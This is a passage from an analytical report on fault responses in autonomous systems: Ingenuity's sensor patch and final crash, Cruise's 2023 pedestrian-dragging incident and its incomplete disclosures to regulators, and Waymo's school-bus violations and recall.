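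In 2022, the Martian winter left Ingenuity with too little solar power to keep warm overnight. Its electronics shut down and cooled to about −80 °C, which many of the parts could not be relied on to survive. During checks before Flight 29, the team found that the inclinometer had stopped working. This sensor uses two accelerometers to measure the direction of gravity before take-off, giving the navigation software its initial estimate of tilt. The sensor is not used in flight, but the software cannot work properly without that estimate.

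NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction*, also by Grip, describes the substitute. The inertial measurement unit also contains accelerometers, which can sense gravity while the helicopter stands still, though less accurately. Because gravity is weaker on Mars, a given accelerometer error produces a tilt error about 2.6 times as large as on Earth. The team judged the resulting tilt estimate good enough for a safe take-off, after which the navigation camera could help correct it.

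Ingenuity would have stayed grounded indefinitely without a substitute for its failed inclinometer, but JPL had written the necessary patch before the helicopter reached Mars. The patch intercepted the inclinometer's useless data packets and replaced them with packets built from the other sensor's readings, so the navigation algorithms needed no change. Nobody could examine the inclinometer, but the repair did not depend on knowing why it had failed. The engineers planned to send the patch, install it and check that it ran as intended before flying. Space Explored's *Ingenuity makes flight 29 after fixing a dead sensor* (2022) reported that Ingenuity then flew 179 metres on Flight 29.

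### Three flights over bare sand

By January 2024, Ingenuity had reached a part of Jezero Crater filled with steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. JPL had designed the helicopter's navigation software for flat ground with plenty of pebbles. As Grip explained in The Space Review's *The ingenuity of technology demos*, the software tracks many features at once and discards those that don't fit the consensus. With too few features, it cannot establish a consensus and may follow the wrong ones.

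Travis Brown, the team's chief engineer, said at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, but that its performance stayed within the range of earlier flights. On Flight 71, on 6 January, the same trouble triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres a second, five times the speed it was designed for, and so had 25 times the sideways kinetic energy. It did not appear to be damaged.

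The team responded with another short hop, as it had after Flight 53. On 18 January, Flight 72 was to climb 12 metres, photograph the surroundings, test the flight systems and come straight down. This time the ground was the hazard, and Ingenuity could take off only from where it had landed. A vertical hop avoided a long journey over the sand, but landing softly still required an accurate estimate of sideways speed. Brown and Grip described the earlier warning signs after the investigation, so the team may not have understood them fully before it flew again. Even so, the team had little evidence to support returning to flight. The helicopter looked intact, but nobody had shown that it could navigate safely over that terrain.

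Ingenuity began its descent 19 seconds after take-off. About a second later, its navigation system could not find enough features to track. By 32 seconds it was on the ground and out of radio contact. The team restored contact the next day, and pictures that arrived six days after the flight showed the damage.

### What the investigators could establish

JPL investigated with AeroVironment, which had supplied major parts of the helicopter. In January 2024, project manager Teddy Tzanetos said a blade might have hit the ground and cut off communications, or a loss of power might have come first and led to the blade strike. He said the lost data meant that "we will never know" which happened.

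By December, the team had rejected the idea that a blade hit the ground. The preferred explanation in JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) is that the navigation system lost track of the ground, so the helicopter landed with too much sideways speed on the slope of a sand ripple. The impact made it pitch and roll abruptly. Grip told CBS News (*Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs*) that the stiff rotor had to turn with the body almost instantly, which put extreme bending loads on the fast-moving blades. All four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The unbalanced rotor then shook so violently that the rest of one blade tore off at its root, and the resulting demand for power cut off communications.

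Some of these steps have much better support than others. Telemetry directly recorded the shortage of trackable features. Photographs indicated that the helicopter bounced, ploughed through the sand and threw it away from the landing gear, which suggests a fast sideways landing. The matching breaks on all four blades suggest similar loads on each, and structural analysis found a weak point where they broke. JPL's *Ingenuity's Navcam Reveals a Missing Rotor Blade* shows that one upper blade separated near the mast, and Perseverance photographed part of a blade about 15 metres away.

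The order of events around touchdown is less certain. Grip acknowledged that fatigue, or unseen damage from Flight 71, might have caused the blades to break just before landing. An early report that contact ended with the helicopter about a metre above the ground is consistent with this, although the last data received could date from a moment before the radio failed. If Flight 71 did weaken the blades, the decision to fly again also contributed to the loss by putting damaged parts back into use.

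Grip called degraded navigation over bland terrain the root cause, possibly combined with steep slopes, but he said that several scenarios fitted the data and this was the most likely one. JPL's written summary said only that the navigation failure "likely" caused the chain of events. The underlying fault that a designer could correct was the use of a navigation system that needed visible texture over terrain that had little. The slope was a possible contributing factor, and Grip thought it was probably the steepest Ingenuity had ever landed on. The investigation recommended navigation that can handle terrain with few features and more robust handling of telemetry when something goes wrong.

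### Retirement from flight

NASA ended Ingenuity's flights on 25 January 2024, before this diagnosis was complete. The key evidence was a picture of one blade's shadow, which showed about a quarter of the blade missing. Most of a blade's lift comes from its outer part, and an unbalanced rotor would shake itself apart. Nobody could replace the blade, and no restriction on speed or height would make the helicopter flyable. Perseverance's core scientific work did not depend on Ingenuity, so retiring it did not disrupt the larger mission.

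Ingenuity's computers, battery and sensors still worked. In April 2024, the team confirmed that the helicopter was running a new software patch that turned it into a stationary testbed. JPL's *NASA's Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Team Says Goodbye for Now* explains that it would wake each day, start its flight computers and collect data, even after losing contact with the rover. Its memory could hold up to 20 years of records, but after contact ended they would be useful only if someone eventually went to collect them. CBS News reported that the rover moved out of range in November 2024, but JPL said that December that Ingenuity was still sending data about once a week.

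### What transfers to commercial machines

Lori Glaze, then head of NASA's planetary science division, said the agency accepted "significantly higher risks" in technology demonstrations such as Ingenuity. No bystander could be hurt, and every flight after the fifth was a bonus. The 15% failure rate in April 2021 was acceptable because a failure left the helicopter parked. The same reasoning could justify operating a delivery robot that sometimes fails to leave its depot, but not one that sometimes stops on a level crossing.

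Fleet size also changes the calculation. If the update after Flight 6 was in place from Flight 9, as planned, it failed to handle dropped pictures once in 45 flights. At that rate, a thousand vehicles each making one trip a day would have about 22 such failures daily. A fleet operator could, however, have tested the colour-camera hypothesis much faster by switching the camera off in half the vehicles and comparing the two groups.

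The Ingenuity team's preparation is easier to copy than the helicopter's hop after Flight 71. The team kept a patch ready for a sensor that might fail, held a second repair in reserve, and switched off a suspected trigger while working on the remedy. The hop is a poor model for a company whose machine has just had a hard impact because, unlike JPL, the company can tow the machine away, inspect it for hidden cracks and test it elsewhere.

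## Cruise in San Francisco: an incomplete report and a return that was cut short

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Four hours later, the car was in a Cruise garage and staff were copying its data. By morning, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging, but Cruise kept its fleet running and did not explain to its regulators what the car had done. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise spent the next year working to return its cars to the road, until its majority owner, General Motors (GM), stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

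Most of the public facts come from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what staff knew and what they told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined why the car behaved as it did. Cruise (2024) filed both with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, after a judge there ordered it to hand over the law firm's report.

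### The collision, second by second

The robotaxi, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off toward the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk against the signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. The times below count from when the robotaxi hit her.

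| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane for the Nissan's | about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
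| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheels triggers a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian only if it had started braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in its lane. The software took another 0.53 seconds. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Drivers typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from that speed takes at least another 1.1 seconds. Even a driver who responded to the Nissan's impact within 2 seconds would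 have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop, but only 2.9 seconds were available.

Exponent's summary goes further, suggesting that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, which puts the last useful moment to brake 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's impact. Outsiders cannot check the calculation because Cruise redacted the braking data, as Luu points out in notes on the reports.

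### Why the car moved again

The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than 30 seconds before the Nissan hit her, but the tracking became intermittent within a second of that impact. The software last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi reached her, and the robotaxi braked only because something was in the road ahead.

When the bumper touched her, the collision detection system used the positions of nearby objects just before impact to determine which part of the car had made contact. She was so close to the car that the lidars, which measure distance with lasers, detected only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

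The car's error about the pedestrian's position determined what it did next. For a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. For a side impact, it was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane. Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. The car had also stopped recognising her as a pedestrian, but that made no difference at this stage, because after a collision the software treats anything that is not a vehicle as a person.

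The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Exponent called the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Correcting the label would have protected people only on that stretch of road.

Once the car was moving, its left-hand camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped after 20 feet because her body was interfering with a wheel, which it registered as a vehicle fault. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 100 feet to find somewhere to pull over.

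Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. As on the Cambrian line, the danger lay in the design.

### What a safety engineer adds

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines in the two reports and drew the engineering lessons that both had left out. He begins well before the impact. The robotaxi gained about 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent in its lane, because its software predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down. Just after she left the lane, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path.

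Koopman's main objection is to the pull-over itself. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, having just struck something it was treating as a person. A remote operator in Arizona connected within five seconds, too late to prevent the movement. According to interview notes in the Quinn Emanuel report, one operator saw the pedestrian flung onto the hood and could "see and hear the bumps". Koopman would have the car wait for that operator. Stationary robotaxis do block traffic, and he suspects that public criticism of stranded Cruise cars encouraged the company to automate the pull-over. But a rule to wait works even when the software is wrong about where the person is, which is when the rule matters most.

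Koopman also notes that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent accepts that a superhuman prediction justified accelerating toward a pedestrian, then excuses the car's late braking because a human could not have reacted in time.

Cruise staff thought it unreasonable to expect a car to anticipate such an accident, and one agreed that a question along these lines from officials was an "insane hypothetical". They had a point about the throw, which was a freak event, but the dragging was much easier to foresee. It required only that the car hit someone low on the ground and then pull over. Anyone designing an automatic pull-over could have asked what happens if a person is underneath.

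### What Cruise knew by the next morning

The first evidence of the dragging came from a contractor at the scene, who took more than 100 photographs and videos, some showing a trail of blood between the point of impact and the car. They were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. A 45-second video from the car that showed the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't alert anyone until 6:28 a.m., when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

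At 3:45 a.m., the director of systems integrity told colleagues in a 77-person chat channel that the car had stopped and then driven on. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m. where the movement was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

Cruise was mostly focused on the press. Early news stories had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and the company wanted to correct them. The communications team did not yet know about the dragging when it drafted a statement that the car came to a complete stop immediately after impact. Staff kept giving reporters that statement into the afternoon of 3 October, along with a video that ended at the moment of impact. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders had decided against issuing a correction.

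That afternoon, engineers showed the leaders a chart of the car's movements. The engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer refused. They thought there was too little evidence to justify a shutdown given the fleet's overall record, and Vogt called the event an "edge case".

This was a decision to keep the system in service unchanged. Cruise had a safety record to support it, having counted the collision as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. But that figure measures how often a robotaxi injures a pedestrian, and the engineers were worried about what the car does afterwards. Cruise had only one case of that, and the car had failed. The engineers also had a partial explanation by then, and nothing in it was specific to that car. Staff preparing for a meeting that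 morning had already noted that the car had misclassified the impact as a minor collision and pulled over, as it was designed to do.

### What officials heard

Cruise contacted officials within hours and met several groups of them on 3 October. It planned to play the 45-second video and wait for questions. This depended on officials seeing the video clearly, but the engineer showing it had a poor home internet connection.

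The first federal briefing was at 10:30 a.m. with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. In a preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". During the briefing, the video froze or blacked out, and nobody from Cruise described the part the officials had missed. Someone said that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Accounts differ on who said it first, but no one from Cruise pointed out that the car had done that. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m.

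An hour after the NHTSA meeting began, Cruise briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. DMV officials remember a video that ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who attended say the whole video played, though with glitches, but one agrees with the officials. A forensic search of the engineer's computer could not determine how much was shown. Neither side claims that Cruise mentioned the dragging. Shortly afterwards, in a message Luu transcribes, the deputy general counsel worried that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian". The DMV did not receive the full video until 13 October, after requesting footage in writing.

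In a third meeting, at 3:30 p.m., Cruise played the same video without interruption to San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. Two Cruise employees in the meeting were seeing the full video for the first time, and the movement startled them. When the connection let people see the whole video, then, it could show them what had happened. This supports Cruise's claim that it was not hiding the footage, but it makes Cruise's silence in the earlier meetings harder to excuse, because staff knew the video had not played properly.

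A federal order requires robotaxi companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report, filed on the afternoon of 3 October, described the Nissan, the braking, the impact and the Nissan driver leaving the scene, but left out that the Cruise car had dragged the pedestrian. The paralegal who wrote the report didn't know about the dragging. The deputy general counsel and the communications director approved the draft, and later edits changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her.

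For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, and in particular about the pedestrian. One replied that there was none, referring to the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal took the reply to cover the whole incident and told NHTSA that there were no updates. Cruise disclosed the dragging only in its 30-day report in early November, after GM had pressed for a fuller account. Its reply to the utilities commission on 19 October enclosed the full video, but the text mentioned the pull-over without saying that a person was under the car.

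### Intent and penalties

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had seen did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise was unlikely to hide a video from the DMV when it had sent that video to NHTSA and shown it to city officials on the same day. The firm blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Its report also includes some evidence of intent, such as second-hand accounts of an employee saying after the DMV meeting that "we dodged a bullet", but the firm reasoned that relief after the meeting did not prove Cruise had planned to mislead the DMV.

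Federal prosecutors took harsher action, charging Cruise with the crime of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends prosecution while the company keeps to agreed terms. The agreement lasts three years, according to Claims Journal (2024). Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe* quotes an official from the Transportation Department's inspector general on the company's "lack of candor".

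These findings concern partly different acts. Cruise's own summary tied Quinn Emanuel's conclusion to the spoken briefings of 3 October, whereas the prosecutors' charge concerned a written report. But Quinn Emanuel had attributed the omissions in Cruise's written reporting to lawyers who misunderstood the rules and a paralegal with little supervision. Cruise's later admission contradicts that innocent explanation.

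NHTSA imposed its own penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024. Under the consent order, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and, according to NHTSA, had to amend four of them to add details about what its driving system had done, so the October omissions were not isolated. The order runs for two years, with an option for a third. It also required Cruise to provide exposure figures that ordinary incident reports lack. NHTSA lists these as mileage, the number of cars operating, whether they had drivers, and any software updates likely to affect their driving.

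Fortune (2024) reported that the utilities commission could also have fined Cruise up to $1.5 million, and that Cruise offered $75,000. The commission approved a $112,500 settlement in June 2024. The suspension cost the company far more than the three penalties, which totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise.

### An inquiry paid for by its subject

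Cruise's chief legal officer suggested an outside inquiry on the day of the suspension. He wrote to a colleague that nobody would trust the word of Cruise employees, so without an outside inquiry there was "no basis for people to believe us". The colleague agreed, hoping to prove the DMV wrong. Cruise and GM hired Quinn Emanuel the next day.

The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and published private messages that badly embarrassed its clients. The report's findings against Cruise deserve a good deal of trust because Cruise was paying for the review. The finding on intent deserves less because it clears the company and rests mostly on what Cruise's own people said and wrote, as the firm interviewed no regulators.

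Cruise's layoffs also limited the firm's access to witnesses. The firm did not learn that two remote operators had described the car's movement until after Cruise had cut 24% of its staff in December. One operator declined an interview and the other did not reply. The firm also could not interview four contractors who had been at the scene. These people were among the best placed to say how early Cruise could have known.

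A larger gap was that neither investigation judged whether the fleet should have kept running on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel left the safety of the cars to engineers, while Exponent excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture. Exponent also relied on data from Cruise, and its report was published with heavy redactions. Koopman, who had no outside funding for his paper, thought Cruise should have stood the fleet down. He advises readers to assume that both reports present the most favourable picture possible. He could work only from what they disclosed, so his analysis cannot fill in the redacted parts.

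### The attempted return

Cruise was already under pressure before October. In August 2023, after a robotaxi collided with a fire engine and a passenger was hurt, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. The suspension on 24 October went further, although Cruise could still test with a safety driver at the wheel. (California can now also restrict a fleet without suspending its permit.)

The DMV gave two grounds. The car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and the company's omission had made it harder for the department to judge that risk. Koopman argues that the poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, shut Cruise down. The first ground would have applied even if Cruise had disclosed everything, so Cruise might have lost the permit anyway, but full disclosure would have let the DMV assess the danger three weeks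 earlier.

To get the permit back, Cruise had to supply a root-cause analysis, show how it had tested its changes, and explain why it had not shared complete data at the start. The explanation mattered because Cruise, like Boeing with the FAA, would have to supply most of the evidence that the repair worked. A regulator that doubts a company's account of a crash has little reason to accept its test results.

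Cruise paused driverless operations in all its markets within days, and later stopped supervised and manual driving too. On 2 November, it filed a recall covering 950 driving systems. The remedy was a software update that Cruise promised to install before any driverless car returned to service. Cruise told NHTSA that the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, but that doesn't show how it would handle other collisions that trap someone under a car. Cruise also changed its management. The chief executive left, nine other people followed in December, and the company created the post of chief safety officer.

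The return began in Phoenix in April 2024, with people driving the cars manually to map the streets. Supervised automated driving followed in May, first in Phoenix and later in Texas, and in September Cruise announced a return to two cities south of San Francisco. This staged return was cautious, but it could reveal little about the repair. A safety driver who feels a collision will stop the car, so the repaired function would seldom act. Mileage alone could not have proved much either. If a robotaxi injures a pedestrian once in five million miles, Cruise would have needed about 15 million miles without an injury, three times its entire record, to show an improvement, because an unimproved fleet would have about a 5% chance of going that far without one. Evidence that the repair worked had to come from simulation and staged collisions.

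Common faults are much easier to assess, as a separate NHTSA inquiry shows. In December 2022, the agency began investigating Cruise cars for blocking traffic when they stopped and for braking so hard that other drivers could hit them. Hard braking happens often enough that NHTSA could compare its frequency before and after software updates. The data showed fewer events after the updates, and the agency closed the inquiry in August 2024 after Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles to cover the changes.

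On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and move its engineers to driver-assistance systems for private cars. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. GM did not blame the crash, but by then Cruise had gone almost 14 months without a driverless service. In that time its rival Waymo had opened to the general public in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public, so it had no record from ordinary service to show whether its repair worked.

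## Waymo and school buses: a repair followed by more violations

In autumn 2025, robotaxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo found a cause and updated its cars by 17 November without pausing its service. Unlike Cruise, Waymo has a record of driving in ordinary traffic after its repair, and that record includes more illegal passes. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked.

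A school bus signals a stop with flashing red lights and a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out from its side. Drivers must stop and wait until the signals end, but in most of Waymo's violations the vehicle stopped and then drove on too soon.

### A fault between two working parts

Waymo gave its diagnosis in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). One part of the software keeps a robotaxi from blocking "priority vehicles", which include city buses and school buses. For example, a robotaxi should move if it is standing where a city bus needs to pull out. That feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how another part of the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

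After that release, a car would slow or stop for a school bus as it should. But the new predictions then sometimes led the software to calculate that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature moved the car past the extended stop arm.

The older feature acted correctly on the information it received, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average than the one it replaced. The weak point was the assumption connecting them, that the software would never judge a car lawfully waiting for a bus to be blocking it. The new predictions apparently violated this assumption, which the old ones had satisfied. Engineers could have passed both parts in separate tests. To find the fault, they had to run the two together in front of a loading bus.

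With Waymo's remedy, the software now prioritises staying stopped for a school bus with active signals over getting out of the way. This is a sound choice because the rule holds even when a prediction is wrong. But it helps only if the software recognises that the vehicle ahead is a school bus and that its signals are on.

Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation does not fit many of the videos, in which the car neither stops nor visibly slows. Austin's school transport director made a similar observation in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The fault described in the recall concerns cars that were already stopping, so it cannot easily explain these cases. Waymo's update also included other improvements to driving around school buses, which suggests that its engineers had found more than one thing to fix.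 Koopman speculates that Waymo had moved to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained network handles most of the driving, but the recall report mentions only a new prediction method.

### Who decided what, and when

The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The media reported that a Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta on the same day, which may have been the same event. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped, then drove around the front of a bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October based on that single media report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar events had already happened.

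During October, Waymo's engineers noticed that passes had become more frequent and traced the cause. Two internal bodies then took the main decisions:

- **30 October:** the Field Safety Committee decided to send out the repair as a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. It also began an analysis of how dangerous the behaviour was by comparison.
- **5 to 17 November:** after validation, Waymo installed the hotfix in stages across the fleet.
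- **2 December:** the Safety Board reviewed the issue, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the report on 10 December.

The committee handles problems that emerge after a release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company's own account, describes a field safety process for collecting concerns from employees, riders, the public and suppliers and deciding what to do about them. The committee can order a repair or restrict where cars drive, as it did in 2026 after trouble in freeway construction zones, according to a later NHTSA recall report. The Safety Board decides whether a problem warrants a recall.

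This division let Waymo repair the cars without waiting for a decision about the recall. It also meant the recall added nothing to the repair. The recall report lists the November update as the remedy and states that every affected car already had it, although Koopman and the school district both treat the November update and the December recall as two attempts at a fix.

Fifty-six days passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout. Waymo's chronology records no restriction near school buses during that time, even after the engineers had identified the fault. It also does not mention a rollback of the August release. A rollback should have removed the faulty combination, but it would also have undone any other improvements in the release.

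### The request to stop during school runs

Lawyers for the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) wrote to Waymo on 20 November, three days after the rollout ended. Their letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. The district did not want its students exposed to the risk while Waymo worked on a solution. It had counted 19 violations since the school year began. Five came after a letter of 5 November in which, by the district's account, Waymo gave assurances that software updates were in place. The rollout started that day, so some of the five may have involved cars that did not yet have the repair. In one case, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed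 in front of the car was still in the road.

Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The Safety Board chose a recall eight days after that email. Waymo did not agree to the pause. Austin ISD's police chief told WSMV that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating" (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

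Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, gave the company's reasons. He told KSAT (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025) that the November updates had raised performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers" and that Waymo's cars had one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers. In January, he said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that none of the Austin events had involved a collision.

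The district's request would have halted Waymo's service for more than eight hours each school day, including both rush hours. Koopman suggested narrower restrictions. Waymo could route cars away from scheduled bus stops at the scheduled times, or have them treat every stopped school bus as loading, whatever its lights showed. He noted that Austin ISD had offered a bus-tracking app since 2016. He wanted Waymo to remove loading school buses from the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to drive, until it had evidence that the cars could handle them. Such a restriction would have left most of the service running, so Waymo's objection to a citywide pause does not explain why it could not adopt a narrower restriction.

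The district had little leverage. In 2017, Texas barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Waymo paid the district's $300 tickets on time, and 25 tickets cost $7,500.

### Does "better than human drivers" mean the fault is gone?

Pausing a fleet during a repair could expose children to more risk if human drivers are more dangerous near school buses than the faulty robotaxis. If Waymo had suspended its morning and afternoon service in Austin, many of its riders would have taken cars with human drivers. Human drivers in Austin illegally pass school buses about 7,000 times a year.

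Waymo's evidence for that claim was thin. The figure on pedestrian injuries covers all driving, so a fault confined to school buses would barely change it. It also comes mostly from earlier software, as Koopman points out, and the August release had introduced a fault that was absent from those miles. The lack of collisions is reassuring but proves little, because Austin and Atlanta had recorded only about 30 passes by mid-January. Thirty passes without a collision are consistent with a collision risk of nearly 10% per pass. The real risk was probably far lower, since the cars could still detect and brake for pedestrians, but 30 passes are too few to show that.

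Koopman made his own comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with roughly 1 per 100 for human-driven cars. This overstates the difference because robotaxis drive much more than private cars. In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that Waymo had 2,000 cars driving two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles per car, which is perhaps four times what a private car covers. Adjusted for distance, Waymo's rate would be about three times that of human drivers, rather than twelve.

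A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers would use illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The rate for human drivers is harder to measure because the cameras on Austin's buses count only the drivers who fail to stop.

Even a perfect comparison with human drivers would not show whether Waymo had removed the fault. Suppose human drivers illegally pass one stopped bus in 100, a robotaxi's old software passes one in 10,000 and its new software passes one in 500. The new software would pass buses a fifth as often as human drivers but 20 times as often as the version it replaced. An operator that compared it only with human drivers would see no reason to look for a fault. To tell whether a repair worked, engineers must compare the software with its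 own earlier versions and check whether each later violation has the same cause. Waymo's Safety Board seems to have accepted part of this, since it considered the human rates and still ordered a recall.

The human average also includes bad drivers. Koopman would instead require a robotaxi to be at least as safe in each specific situation as a careful and competent driver, who does not pass a loading school bus. A ticket may also change how a person drives. An Austin ISD police official said that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not receive another ticket. Waymo's cars share software, so the whole fleet keeps a fault until engineers remove it.

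### The passes after the repair

Some of the violations happened too late to be explained by the rollout. WSMV described a December video of a Waymo car driving past a bus, stopping briefly and then continuing. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations, five more than it had by 20 November.

The district had put the autumn rate at 1.5 violations a week. If holidays took up three of the eight weeks to mid-January, that rate would have produced seven or eight violations. The actual count was five, but an unchanged rate would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time. The repair did not eliminate the violations, and this count doesn't show whether it reduced them.

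In early December, Waymo brought two cars to an Austin ISD car park for a four-hour session with seven school buses from different manufacturers. According to Ekbatani, the district then saw two or three more violations. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) that the session had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". Light patterns matter if a car can fail to recognise a bus's signals, but the recall report described a different fault, in which a car had already responded to the bus and then moved on. The session was useful, but Waymo held it after declaring the repair complete, and it would have been more valuable in October.

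On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, then passed it after a remote worker wrongly answered the car's question about the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event. Just before 8 a.m., the empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was coming the other way on a four-lane street. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise its cars in unclear situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

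Five human drivers broke the law there, which supports Waymo's view that humans drive poorly around school buses, but not the claim that Waymo had solved the problem. The November repair may have worked as designed that morning, because it keeps a car stationary for a bus with active signals and the remote agent had just reported that there was no such bus. But the system's design allowed one wrong answer to a yes-or-no question to release a car that had stopped correctly. NHTSA had already asked Waymo in December what criteria govern such decisions and how the company changes the interface its remote agents use.

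The NTSB is also investigating the other Austin passes, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It has not yet determined a probable cause.

### The recall query of November 2026

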